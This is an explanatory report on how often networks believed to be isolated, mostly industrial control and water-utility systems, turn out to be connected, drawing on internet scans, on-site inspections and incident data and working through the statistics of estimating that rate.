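# How often network isolation fails in systems believed to be disconnected

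## What network isolation means and how its failures are counted

Network isolation means running a computer system with no path to the internet or any other outside network. Operators use it where an intrusion would do the most harm: in classified military networks, nuclear plants, election equipment, and the industrial control systems (computers, controllers and operator screens) that run pumps, turbines and production lines. Some AI developers also isolate AI test environments, the computers on which they run a model and measure what it does.

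An operator who believes that no path leads out of a system is relying on assumed isolation, whether or not the belief is true. If a path exists and the operator doesn't know about it, the system has an unrecognised connection. Such a connection may not cause any visible fault. For example, a pump can keep running normally after a contractor leaves a modem attached to its control system.

It is hard to measure how often systems believed to be isolated are actually connected, because people use the word "isolated" for several different arrangements and nobody keeps a list of the systems that are supposed to be offline.

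### Grades of separation

The strictest arrangement is the air gap, in which a system has no network connection, wired or wireless, to outside networks. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gave the standard wording: the two systems have no physical connection, and data moves between them only by hand. Data can still cross an air gap, as in Shirey's example of a person carrying a disk from computer A to computer B. The wording leaves unclear whether radio links are allowed, and in 2022 members of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the certificates that secure websites, discussed changing it. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, was replying to a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly".

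A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, is hardware that physically lets data pass in only one direction. A power station can use one to send out its turbine readings while letting nothing back in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre points out in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* that a wrong setting cannot accidentally restore two-way traffic, because the hardware fixes the direction ("operational technology" is the agencies' broader term for industrial control systems and similar technology). The same guidance warns that a diode guarantees only the direction of data. A diode that points inwards will still let infected files through.

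Other arrangements let traffic flow both ways and restrict it with encryption or filtering rules rather than a physical barrier. Operators with widely spread sites often have to rent lines from a telephone company. For them, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), written with partner agencies abroad, accepts strong encryption over shared lines as "effective isolation". Firewalls, which pass or block traffic according to rules that staff write, are more common. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, calls them "very flexible isolation devices" and describes them as typically the main protection for industrial equipment. That flexibility also means staff can write a rule wrongly. NIST adds that control of outgoing traffic varies considerably in practice.

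All of these are called isolated partly because they serve the same purpose and partly because official usage encourages it. The Australian Signals Directorate reserves "physical separation" for networks that share no switches, routers or computers with anything else, and uses "isolation" for the ability to disconnect and carry on working. Under that definition, a plant can have an excellent isolation capability and still be online every day. The NCSC describes a site as isolated whether staff have pulled out the cables or changed the network rules. "Air gap" is also used loosely. According to NIST's glossary entry for *logical perimeter*, people commonly use the term for the point at which a human reviewer checks a system's output before release, even though the system can still be physically connected to the network beyond that point.

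An operator who tells an auditor that a network is isolated may therefore be right in one sense and wrong in another, which affects how failures are counted. If the auditor then finds a firewalled link to the office network that the operator already knew about and thought unremarkable, the link counts as a connection but not as an unrecognised one.

### How the boundary fails

Isolated systems still need files and support from outside. In a column for Communications of the ACM, controls engineer Eric Byres lists some examples: corrected control logic from a consultant, a patch for the program that displays the manuals, a new process recipe from the laboratory, virus signatures, and remote help from the vendor. Byres argues that if staff unplug the network cable, they will bring the files in by USB drive, laptop or modem, which are harder to manage and just as easy to infect. Most failures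 follow one of four routes.

- Maintenance links are connections that somebody, often a contractor, installs for repair, support or remote monitoring, and that may outlive the job.
- Removable media are USB drives, discs and similar devices that people carry between systems, with Stuxnet as the familiar example of malware that travelled this way.
- Misconfiguration is a wrong rule, route or cable that opens a path through a boundary that was sound on paper.
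- Permitted channels are connections that the operator knowingly allows for a limited purpose, such as installing software, and that turn out to carry more than that.

Records are a poor guide to the first and third of these. The NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside a plant, which may not appear on any network diagram even though it is part of the network's edge. Purchased equipment can also contain communication devices that are not listed in its documentation.

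"Isolation failure" can mean that an unrecognised connection exists or that data or code has crossed the boundary against the operator's intention, and the routes differ in which kind they produce. A forgotten modem is a failure of the first kind from the day it is installed, even if nobody ever dials it. An infected USB drive produces only the second kind, because the malware gets in but the air gap remains intact. A permitted channel likewise produces only the second kind, as long as the operator knows where it leads. If it reaches further than the operator thinks, it also contains an unrecognised connection.

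This distinction somewhat weakens Byres's conclusion that all control systems "are connected to the outside world in some fashion", because he counts a USB drive as a connection. Under Shirey's definition, a plant that receives its updates only on a USB drive still has an air gap. Byres's column is a good argument that code will get in, but it doesn't show that every operator who believes their system has an air gap is wrong about the wiring. Byres himself reluctantly allows that reactor controls in nuclear plants may be a real exception.

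### The quantity to estimate

The quantity to estimate is P(C | B), the probability that a system has a connection to an outside network (C) given that its operator believes it has none (B). Across a whole population, this is the prevalence, meaning the share of supposedly isolated systems that have an unrecognised connection at a given moment.

The rate of use, as distinct from prevalence, measures how often an intruder, a piece of malware or a program inside the system actually uses an unrecognised connection. Suppose that 1,000 operators believe their sites to be isolated, that 90 are wrong, and that intruders get into two of those 90 sites in a year. Prevalence is 9%, and the rate of use is about 2% per connection per year. Someone who counted only the break-ins would put prevalence at 0.2%.

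Prevalence and rate of use can also change independently. Prevalence depends on what operators, contractors and equipment do. The rate of use depends on who is looking for a way through, and it can rise sharply without any change in the wiring. The belief that a network is disconnected may also contribute to failures. Microsoft, in a blog post on separate government networks, warns that staff who feel safe behind an air gap take basic precautions for granted. Microsoft sells the cloud services that such networks forgo, and the post offers no data, but the claim is plausible because people seldom look for a connection they are sure does not exist.

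### Three kinds of evidence and their gaps

Internet scans produce the largest counts. A scanner sends requests to public internet addresses and records which devices answer, and the form of the answer often reveals the type of equipment. New Zealand's cyber security agency reported on one such scan in *Preventing unintentional operational technology device exposure* (NCSC-NZ, 2025). The scan found industrial devices reachable from the internet, and the agency judged it "highly likely" that their owners were unaware of the risk.

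The finding shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. A scan detects only devices that are online, so it misses the systems that are properly offline, which make up most of the denominator. If a scan found 200 devices whose owners thought they were disconnected, prevalence would be 2% in a country with 10,000 supposedly isolated systems and 20% in a country with 1,000. Owners who are unaware of a risk may also still know about the connection. Some of the New Zealand owners may have put their devices online on purpose, without thinking about who else could reach them. Even a complete survey of the owners of exposed devices would give P(B | C), the share of connected systems whose operators believe they are disconnected, rather than P(C | B), the share of systems believed to be disconnected that are actually connected.

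The numerator is also uncertain. Security researchers put decoys on the internet that imitate industrial controllers to attract and study attackers. Scanning services try to filter these out, but *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* cautions that the filters are unlikely to be perfect, so the 2025 study's exposure figures may include decoys and omit real devices. Scans also miss every path that does not respond to unsolicited requests, such as a link into an office network that is itself online, or a machine that only makes outgoing connections.

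Inspections come closer to measuring how often isolation fails, because an inspector starts with a system and then looks for connections, so the number of systems inspected provides a denominator. But the systems inspected are not a random sample. Some companies ask for an assessment because they take security seriously, and their networks may be better than average. Others get one because something has already gone wrong. The best-known figure of this kind, which Byres quotes from Sean McGurk, a former US homeland security official, rests on "hundreds of vulnerability assessments in the private sector", but inspecting hundreds of sites does not correct for skewed selection. An inspection also shows a system at only one moment. NIST notes that risk assessments in general are typically "point-in-time reports" and need updating.

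Incident reports give the most detail but are the worst source for estimating failure rates. They cover only failures that somebody noticed and disclosed, and people mostly notice a connection when it is used. An unused connection can stay open for six years without being reported. A good investigation can establish the exposure time, which is the interval between the creation of an unrecognised connection and its discovery or removal. A scan usually cannot. The NCSC includes exposure time in its list of things to establish about any device found exposed.

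### The arithmetic

If inspectors examine n systems and find unrecognised connections in k of them, the simplest estimate of prevalence is k/n. This estimate is imprecise when the sample is small. For example, if 3 of 20 systems have unrecognised connections, the estimate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%.

When k is zero, the estimated proportion is also zero, which understates the uncertainty. In this case, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on prevalence of about 3/n, where n is the number of systems inspected. This follows because, if the true prevalence is p, the chance that n independent systems all show no connection is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Thirty inspections that find no connection therefore put the upper bound at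 about 10%, and 300 put it at about 1%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and gave it for n above 30. For smaller samples it somewhat overstates the upper bound on the failure rate. For ten systems with no observed failures, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

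The result is an upper bound and a poor estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution may backfire when people use them in further calculations. After 30 clean inspections the bound is 10%, but somebody who began by treating every prevalence from 0 to 100% as equally likely would now expect about 3%. A planner who multiplied the 10% through a chain of later steps would be treating a cautious limit as a best estimate. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, object to another misuse, which is to take three as a reasonable ceiling for the number of events in a future series. That number also varies by chance, which adds to the uncertainty about p.

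Two assumptions, that trials are independent and that inspectors find every connection present, matter more for networks than for surgery. Ten substations that the same contractor wired from the same drawing are closer to one trial than to ten. If inspections catch only half of the connections present, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The last formula joins prevalence to exposure time. Let U be the average time from the removal of one unrecognised connection to the appearance of the next, and D the average exposure time. Over the long run the share of time for which the site is connected is

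prevalence = D / (U + D).

A site that gains a connection on average ten years after the last one was removed, and keeps each connection for one year, is connected for 1/11 of the time, or about 9%. If the operator instead finds and removes each connection after a month, the duration D falls to a twelfth of a year and prevalence falls to about 0.8%, even though the average gap before a new connection is still ten years. This reduction is a reason to run the regular reachability tests that the Australian Signals Directorate recommends during isolation, in which monitoring tools keep trying to get from one network to the other and alert staff if they succeed.

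Monthly checks do not reduce U. If connections occur at random at a constant average rate, the chance that a clean site gains at least one within five years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%, however often the operator checks. The 0.8% is the relevant figure for an operator who fears slow espionage, while the 39% is relevant for one whose system must not touch the internet even for an afternoon.

Average exposure times can also mislead, because an inspection is more likely to find long-lasting connections. The one-year average in the example could come from a site where half the connections last a week and half last two years. At any given moment, 99% of the open connections would be two-year ones, because they stay open so much longer. An inspector who visited such sites once each would find almost only these and calculate an average of two years instead of one.

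## Industrial controllers found by scanning the internet

Published counts of industrial devices reachable from the public internet range from 179 to nearly 20 million. Most of that spread comes from differences in which requests the researchers sent, which replies they accepted, and whether they counted addresses, devices or sites. The large scans by companies agree much more closely and are the biggest body of evidence on connected control systems, but they provide much less evidence on how many owners believed their systems were disconnected.

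### How a scan works

A scanner sends each request to a public internet address and a port, a number that identifies one of the services running on a machine. Each industrial protocol (the format in which controllers exchange readings and commands) has a usual port. Modbus, a decades-old protocol common in factories and power grids, normally uses port 502. For Comparitech's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk*, a researcher probed port 502 across the internet in 2026 and received 311 responses.

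An open port is weak evidence of an industrial controller, because any program can use any port. A careful scanner therefore also sends a request in the industrial protocol and checks whether the reply makes sense. *Uncovering Vulnerable Industrial Control Systems from the Internet Core* (Nawrocki, Schmidt and Wählisch, 2019) compared the results of these two steps in data from Censys, a company that scans the whole internet continuously. About 8.4 million machines accepted a connection on the Modbus port, but only 126,984 of them, under 2%, replied in Modbus. The numbers for the Siemens controller protocol were 7.2 million and 24,946. Both protocols have low port numbers that plenty of other software also uses. BACnet, a protocol for heating and lighting in buildings, has a high port number that little else uses, and 98% of the machines that responded on it were genuine.

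A genuine reply often includes the device's maker, model and firmware version, which the device sends without requiring a password. Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, stores these replies, which lets many researchers search its archive instead of sending requests themselves.

The next step is to remove decoys, some of which are crude. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, found 42 devices in the United States that presented themselves as controllers made by Rockwell Automation, a large American manufacturer. All 42 reported the same serial number and sat on cloud networks. Real controllers have unique serial numbers and sit next to the equipment they run, so Cheek dropped every device on a cloud network and every serial number that appeared on eight or more unrelated addresses. More convincing decoys require subtler tests. *Time-to-Lie* (2024) used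 two standard network diagnostics, ping and traceroute, to reconstruct a value that a machine's operating system writes into each packet it sends. This value can differ between a real controller and a server imitating one.

Many of the exposed systems found by scanning may be decoys. *Rouxii* (2026) cites a census of roughly 150,000 exposed systems in which about one in five was a decoy or otherwise anomalous. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* points out that Shodan's decoy labels give only a lower bound, because they appear to match the signatures of known decoy software.

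Finally, the researcher tries to identify the device's owner. Public registries list the organisation that holds each block of addresses, and sometimes that is the operator. Otherwise the researcher has to infer the owner from other details. In one city that attackers hit in 2026, the security firm Forescout found 15 Rockwell devices with neighbouring addresses, similar serial numbers and identical GPS coordinates. They could plausibly belong to the city's water utility, which has 20 wells, but nothing in the devices' replies confirmed this.

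### Current counts

Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) gives an average of about 134,000 internet addresses running industrial services or tools in early 2026, up roughly 4% from 129,000 in 2024. The United States has over 40,000, about as many as all of Europe. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026), from the security ratings company Bitsight, reports around 180,000 addresses a month during 2025 across 15 protocols. On the 13 protocols that Bitsight had already tracked in 2024, the count peaked in January 2025 and then stayed near 170,000.

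Forescout has tracked a single make, Rockwell, for longer. In its Shodan data, the number of Rockwell controllers on the internet fell 47%, from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026, then rose slightly to 4,407 by 3 August. Rockwell told customers in 2018, 2024 and 2026 not to put controllers directly on the internet, which may have helped. The decline isn't typical of all makes, since neither Censys nor Bitsight found a comparable fall in its total.

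Other counts differ widely from these. Comparitech received 311 responses, which filtering reduced to 179 devices. *Two Decades of SCADA Exploitation* (Duque Antón, Fraunholz and colleagues, 2019) reported about 1.45 million exposed industrial connections. The paper first appeared at a 2017 conference, so the search is at least that old. *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2021) searched Shodan for commonly used devices and found just over 13,000. The highest figure comes from *The Cartography of Risk* (2026), a study by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks with Siemens and the Idaho National Laboratory. It counted nearly 20 million "operational technology-related" devices in 2024, up from 6 million in 2023.

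| Source | Date | What the researchers counted | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparitech | 2026 | Modbus devices after strict filtering | 179 |
| Forescout | 3 August 2026 | Rockwell controllers in Shodan | 4,407 |
| *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* | Published 2021 | Common industrial devices in Shodan | Over 13,000 |
| *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* | Published 2025 | Devices on 15 protocols in Shodan | 68,243 |
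| Censys | Early 2026 | Hosts with industrial services or tools | About 134,000 |
| Umbelino | 2025, monthly | Addresses on 15 protocols | About 180,000 |
| Duque Antón and colleagues | 2017 or earlier | Any reply on the usual industrial ports | 1,454,798 |
| Palo Alto Networks | 2024 | "OT-related" devices | Nearly 20 million |

### Why the counts differ

The 1.45 million figure comes from counting open ports without sending a follow-up query to check what is running on them. Some 70% of the hits came from one port, 2222, which administrators also commonly use for remote logins to ordinary servers. Duque Antón and colleagues identified 137 of the entries as decoys but left them in the total, and judged that a majority of the entries were probably working systems. The two-stage results from Censys make such a majority very unlikely. *Online Discoverability and Vulnerabilities of ICS/SCADA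 Devices in the Netherlands* (2020) shows how large the error can be in one country. Almost 70,000 systems responded to the study's searches, and 989 of them were real industrial devices.

Comparitech's figure is too low. Censys had found well over 100,000 machines using Modbus several years earlier. Comparitech's strict filter removed only 132 responses, so the scan itself must have missed nearly all of these machines.

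Changing addresses alone can't explain the 20 million figure from Palo Alto Networks. Umbelino warns that a yearly total overstates the number of devices online at once, because it counts a device again each time its address changes. But even if all 180,000 of Bitsight's addresses had been new every month, the year's total would be only about 2.2 million. The Palo Alto Networks category must include a much wider range of equipment than controllers, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many control systems are exposed.

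Counts also differ, by smaller amounts, depending on whether they cover services, hosts or sites. *Global ICS Exposures* (Hannenberg, 2025) gives Censys's 2024 total as over 145,000 services, but Censys counted 129,000 hosts that year, because one host can run several services. The number of sites is lower still, since a site can have several hosts. Cheek took 434 American hosts with Rockwell equipment, merged those with neighbouring addresses on the same network, and got 285 groups, or 1.52 hosts per group. The sample wasn't random, and the method can wrongly merge two customers who bought their connections together. Dividing the 2,945 American Rockwell hosts that Censys reported on 30 July 2026 by 1.52 gives roughly 1,900 sites.

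The number of devices found also depends on the wording of the query. Forescout searched Shodan for Rockwell's vendor label and found 2,844 devices in the United States. At about the same time, Cheek searched Shodan for a product name and found 1,610.

The timing of a search also affects what it finds. Umbelino describes industrial devices as changing address often, but Cheek followed American Rockwell devices by serial number for a month and found that only 28 of 2,623 had appeared at more than one address. Both may be right, because Bitsight covers many makes and countries, while Cheek's devices were mostly on American mobile networks, which tend to leave a device on the same address. But many of Cheek's devices did not answer every search. With decoys excluded, a search at one moment returned 1,512 devices and a month of searches returned 2,810. These intermittent links are a bigger problem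 for an operator than changing addresses, because someone who checks a site once and finds nothing may have checked while the link was down.

### Mobile modems and missing owners

About 70% of the hosts Censys counts are on consumer and mobile networks. The concentration is just as strong for Rockwell equipment. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* found 5,219 Rockwell hosts worldwide in April 2026, 49% of them on one American carrier, Verizon. Many are probably in pump houses, well sites and substations where nobody works and a mobile modem is the easiest way to connect.

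In such an installation, the modem holds the public address and forwards requests to the controller behind it. In one Censys dataset that Cheek examined, more than a third of the Rockwell hosts were running the management software of two modem brands. The address is registered to the phone company rather than the controller's operator, and its location data point to where the carrier's traffic joins the internet, which can be in a different state from the controller.

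A researcher who finds an exposed controller on a carrier's network can therefore contact only the carrier, which doesn't run the equipment or have authority to change it, and the utility may never hear about the problem.

The utility's own staff may also not know about the modem. In July 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that operators, vendors and system integrators (contractors who assemble control systems) install modems that may be missing from records and routine scans. A utility that scans only the addresses registered in its own name won't find a modem whose address belongs to a phone company, so a maintenance link can go unrecognised. Cheek judges, with moderate confidence, that contractors installed a substantial share of the exposed devices and that these are missing from the operators' inventories, but says that this kind of data can't establish ownership.

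### Warning the owners

Researchers who try to notify the owners of exposed systems can reach few of them. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020) examined servers that use a newer industrial protocol and found 493 systems that gave unprotected access to potentially sensitive data or functions. The researchers searched the servers' contents for email addresses, investigated others by hand, and found contact details for 50, about 10%. These included systems for sewerage, car parks and hotels. One operator asked for security advice, and its device later had access control. Meanwhile, 24 more devices using one of the certificates the study had flagged appeared after the first reply to the researchers.

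Warning owners may not change what they do. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) compared organisations that had received a security report with others that had not. Eight months after the first scan, recipients had fixed 23 of 44 serious problems (52%) and the others 19 of 35 (54%). The study covered general security faults at shipping and port organisations, and its samples were so small that it could have missed a real improvement of 15 or 20 percentage points. It still shows why notification studies need a comparison group, since without one the 52% would have looked like the effect of the report.

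The best result came from a case involving a regulator. According to BriefGlance's *Censys Formalizes Elite Cyber Unit to Map Global Internet Threats*, Censys found over 400 exposed control screens at American water facilities and worked with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to secure more than 96% of them. The French report, by contrast, was a single email with no follow-up and no authority behind it. Censys and the EPA also already knew that the screens belonged to water facilities, whereas a researcher who finds an anonymous modem doesn't know what facility it belongs to or whom to contact. The 96% therefore shouldn't be applied to exposed controllers in general.

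Public warnings may prompt owners to disconnect their controllers even when nobody has identified those owners. Between 7 April 2026, when US agencies warned about attacks on Rockwell controllers, and 30 July, Censys's count of American Rockwell hosts fell 24%, from 3,891 to 2,945. Cheek cautions that two snapshots can't distinguish controllers that owners disconnected from those whose links happened to be down.

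Repair rates don't measure how many owners were unaware that their systems were online. "Secured" can mean that an owner added a password to a screen that was online on purpose, and an owner who disconnects after a warning may have known about the link for years. To find out, a notifier would have to ask each owner what they had believed before the warning and record the answers.

### The 2026 attacks on Rockwell controllers

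The April warning, which CISA (2026) updated on 22 July, attributed the attacks to hackers affiliated with Iran, who had been getting into internet-facing Rockwell controllers since at least March. US agencies link them to a campaign that began in November 2023 and compromised at least 75 of another manufacturer's controllers at American water facilities. Censys' *Research Report* (2024) describes one victim, the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, where the intruders reached a controller at a remote pumping station.

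A larger wave began five days later. Minnesota reported attacks on more than 30 water systems. Attackers shut down the computer controls of the water plant in Braham, and in Plymouth they affected two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations, all on mobile connections. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported incidents in at least seven states by 30 July. The effects included flooding and loss of water pressure, and some utilities issued boil-water notices or ran their equipment by hand for extended periods. The number of states soon rose to at least 12, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*.

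The evidence that Iran was responsible is weaker for the July wave than for the earlier attacks. CBS News cites officials who suspect Iran-backed hackers. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) treats the attacks as Iranian, while *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) calls them the suspected work of Iran-linked groups. But the US government had not publicly named anyone, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month*. Forescout found similar methods and equipment but no confirmed link to the campaign described in the April advisory.

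In July, attackers targeted exposed controllers more often, although the number exposed had not grown. Forescout's count of exposed Rockwell controllers had reached its lowest point in June. CISA counted over 100 water systems that attackers targeted in July. If each had one of the roughly 1,900 exposed Rockwell installations, attackers tried about 5% of them that month. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because CISA's count may include failed attempts and systems without Rockwell equipment.

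Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Warns Water Utilities* that many of the affected controllers were connected directly to mobile modems with no firewall in between. This lack of protection doesn't show that the utilities were unaware of the connections. A small utility that checks its water towers from a phone, for example, plainly knows about the link.

### What a scan can show about assumed isolation

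Most scan results can't be counted as isolation failures, because operators connect unstaffed sites deliberately to avoid the expense of sending someone to read a gauge. A scan can test assumed isolation directly only where operators have already said publicly that their systems are offline, as with American voting systems.

Scans also miss systems that respond only to approved addresses, such as one behind a firewall that admits traffic from a single address. Two studies looked for such systems by recording samples of passing traffic instead of sending requests.

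Nawrocki and colleagues analysed traffic sampled from October 2017 to April 2018 at a European exchange point (a facility where networks pass traffic to each other) and on a link between Japan and the United States. They first removed traffic from known scanners and from addresses that had contacted their own decoys. Censys's scans had found none of the remaining industrial devices on the Japan–US link. At the exchange point, the scans had found 65% of the Siemens devices receiving traffic but none of the Modbus devices. The most regularly active host, at a building company, appeared on 146 of 179 days, which suggests a working installation.

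*Assessing the Use of Insecure ICS Protocols via IXP Network Traffic Analysis* (Barbieri, Conti and colleagues, 2020) analysed a month of traffic samples from a regional internet exchange in Italy and identified 168 machines exchanging industrial traffic. Shodan listed 440 industrial machines on the networks connected to that exchange, but only two of them were among the 168. Another 72 of Shodan's machines appeared in the samples without any industrial traffic, so they may have been idle or wrongly labelled.

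The overlap of two is striking but should be discounted somewhat. More than half of the Italian industrial traffic used two messaging protocols that are also common in household and office gadgets, and the exchange carries only part of the region's traffic. Scans and traffic samples also measure different things, since a scan finds machines that respond to unsolicited requests and a traffic sample finds machines that are exchanging data. Still, both studies show that a scan can miss most of the industrial systems that communicate over the internet. They don't show that operators wrongly believed these systems were disconnected, since two sites that exchange readings every minute are probably doing so on purpose.

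Scans also don't reliably show how long a device has been exposed. Cheek had no historical records of replies and declined to estimate how long the devices had been online. Forescout found traces of old remote-access services at utilities in the affected cities, including a server that had shown only a default page since April 2019. That suggests some owners forget such equipment for years, but a forgotten web server doesn't necessarily give access to a controller.

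### A rough rate for American water utilities

Umbelino points out that countries rarely have a total count of their industrial devices, and instead divides the number of exposures by industrial energy use. That gives about 13 exposures per terawatt-hour for Portugal and about 3 for the United Kingdom. The ratio helps rank countries, but it doesn't measure the share of systems that are exposed.

CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* gives the official total of US public water systems as 152,000. Many are tiny, such as a single well at a campground, and have no networked controller. The table uses the Censys count of Rockwell hosts to estimate the share of utilities with a controller directly on the internet.

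| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| American Rockwell hosts | 2,945 | Censys, 30 July 2026 |
| Divide by hosts per installation | 1.52 | Cheek's sample |
| Share that belongs to water utilities | 50% | Assumption |
| Multiply for links that were down | 1.86 | Cheek's month-long count divided by the count at one moment |
| Multiply for other makes | 2 | Assumption |
| Exposed utilities | About 3,600 | Assumes one installation per utility |
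| Utilities with networked controllers | 50,000 | Assumption, about a third of 152,000 |
| Share exposed | About 7% | 3,600 / 50,000 |

The share would be 2.4% if the denominator included all 152,000 systems. If exposed utilities typically have three sites each, the share would be a third as large, whichever denominator is used.

This is P(C), the chance that a utility is connected, whatever its staff believe. The quantity of interest, P(C | B), follows from Bayes' rule:

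P(C | B) = P(C) × P(B | C) / P(B).

Here P(B) is the share of all utilities that believe their controllers are disconnected, and P(B | C) is the share of exposed utilities that believe this. Scans measure neither, so the same scan data is compatible with different values of P(C | B). If half of all utilities and a quarter of the exposed ones believe their controllers are disconnected, P(C | B) is 7% × 0.25 / 0.5, or about 3.5%. It falls to 1.4% if only a tenth of the exposed utilities believe this, and rises to 7% if half do. If every exposed utility connected its controllers knowingly, it is zero.

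A few percent is therefore a reasonable guess for direct exposure to the internet in this sector. Most of the uncertainty is about whether operators believe these systems are disconnected. The guess excludes indirect paths through an office network or a firewall.

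## Inspections of industrial and government networks said to be separate

On-site inspectors can find links that internet scans miss, such as a cable between a control room and the company's offices. The best-known claim from these inspections is that no control network has ever turned out to be separate. It comes from Sean McGurk, who in 2011 directed the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations centre.

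### McGurk's 11 connections

McGurk made the claim on 25 May 2011, while answering questions from a congressional subcommittee. According to the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Cybersecurity* (2011), he had been describing control systems that are 10, 20 or 30 years old and cannot run modern security software. He then said that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his department had never found the operations network separated from the "enterprise network", the office network used for ordinary business. The assessors found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and up to 250 in some extreme cases.

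These are counts of links between two networks inside one company. An office network is normally online, so a link into it could give an intruder an indirect route to the controllers, but the intruder would have to get into the office network first and then past any firewall in between. McGurk did not say how many of the 11 links an outsider could have used, and some were minor. FedScoop's *Industrial control systems at high risk* quotes his later example of a printer that both networks shared to save the company time and money.

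The average is also a poor guide to a typical company. If there were 200 assessments and five of the sites had 250 links each, those five would account for more than 6 of the 11 links in the average, and the other 195 sites would have about five links each.

In 2011 McGurk did not say what the companies had believed, so they may have known about every link. Several years later, after leaving government, he told a conference that in every assessment he "was told that there was no connectivity" and that this was never accurate. He had by then conducted over 500 assessments around the world. Taken literally, his statement would put P(C | B), the chance that a system believed to be isolated is connected, at 100%.

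McGurk's statement is hard to take literally. Companies often link production to the office on purpose, to track output and plan orders, and it would be strange if not one of 500 had mentioned such a link. The average he gave was still 11, as in 2011, which suggests that he was repeating a remembered figure rather than giving a new count. The quotation also leaves unclear what the companies said they had no connection to. The reporter inserted "Internet" in brackets, but McGurk's next sentence is about links between the control network and the business network.

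People in the same company can hold different beliefs about whether a network is isolated. Somebody installed each of the 11 connections, so somebody once knew about it. The manager who briefs the inspectors can sincerely say that there are none while a technician in the same building uses one every day. For containment, the relevant belief is that of whoever decides what is safe to run on the network.

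### What 200 assessments would prove

"Hundreds" is too vague to serve as a denominator. If it means 200 networks, and none was separate, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3/200, or 1.5%, on the share of networks that are separate. At least 98.5% would then have a link to the business network.

That bound holds only for the kind of company that asked for an assessment. McGurk told the subcommittee that the service was "completely voluntary" and his teams had carried out 75 risk assessments in the previous year. The department's teams had visited firms ranging from one with seven employees to some of the largest in the country, and some were dealing with an intrusion at the time. A company with no link between its control room and its offices has less reason to ask for help.

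A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let b be the upper bound in the sample, and let r be the chance that the owner of a separate network asks for an assessment, relative to the owner of a connected one. The upper bound for the whole population is then

s = b / (b + r(1 − b)).

If both kinds of owner are equally likely to ask for an assessment, r is 1 and the bound stays at 1.5%. If owners of separate networks are a tenth as likely to ask, the bound rises to 13%, and if they are a fiftieth as likely, it rises to 43%. McGurk's testimony does not include the information needed to estimate r. Assessing several sites at one company would weaken the result further, because the sites probably share a design. Two hundred assessments spread over 50 companies would be closer to 50 independent trials, with a bound of 6% before any correction for who asked.

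McGurk's figures are therefore good evidence that nearly all the companies his department visited had links between their control networks and the business network. They can't show what share of all control networks had such links, and the 2011 version can't show how many operators were mistaken.

### The Dragos series

Dragos, an American company specialising in industrial control system security, publishes yearly percentages from its work for customers. Its *ICS Cybersecurity Year in Review 2020* (2021) lists that work as architecture reviews, vulnerability assessments, penetration tests, tabletop exercises and incident response, in sectors from electricity and water to food and mining. These activities vary considerably in how likely they are to find a hidden connection. A penetration tester tries to break into the network, whereas participants in a tabletop exercise discuss an imagined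 attack and may not inspect the wiring.

| Year of the work | External connections | What the figure covers | Weak separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100% | Networks believed to be air-gapped | 71% of engagements |
| 2020 | 33% | Networks believed to be air-gapped | 88% of engagements |
| 2021 | 70% | External connections in general | – |
| 2022 | 53% | External connections in general | 50% of engagements |
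| 2023 | 20% | Assessment reports with a finding on external connections | 28% of engagements |
| 2025 | – | – | 81% of assessments |

Only the figures for 2019 and 2020 bear on assumed isolation. Dragos labelled them as external routable connections to control networks "believed to be air-gapped". A connection is routable if ordinary network equipment can forward traffic across it from one network to another. The obvious reading is that these figures give P(C | B). On that reading, every supposedly air-gapped network that Dragos examined in 2019 had an external connection, as did a third of those it examined in 2020.

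The company's own summary of the report casts some doubt on that reading. Dragos' *2020 ICS Cybersecurity Year in Review* gives 100% as the share of external connections that were on networks believed to be air-gapped, not the share of supposedly air-gapped networks that had external connections, and the figure doesn't match the 33% for 2020. This may be an editing slip, but the choice of measure can change the result substantially. For example, if 12 customers in 60 engagements believed they had an air gap, four of the 12 were wrong, and 30 of the 60 networks had an external connection, the share of supposed air gaps that failed would be 4/12, or 33%. The share of externally connected networks believed to be air-gapped would be 4/30, or 13%, and the share of all engagements with such a finding would be 4/60, or 7%.

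The chart also gives percentages without counts. If three customers in 2020 believed they had an air gap and one was wrong, the 95% confidence interval around the 33% runs from about 1% to 91%. If ten out of 30 were wrong, it runs from 17% to 53%. With as few as three such customers a year, the fall from 100% to 33%, which Dragos described as a significant improvement, could easily be chance.

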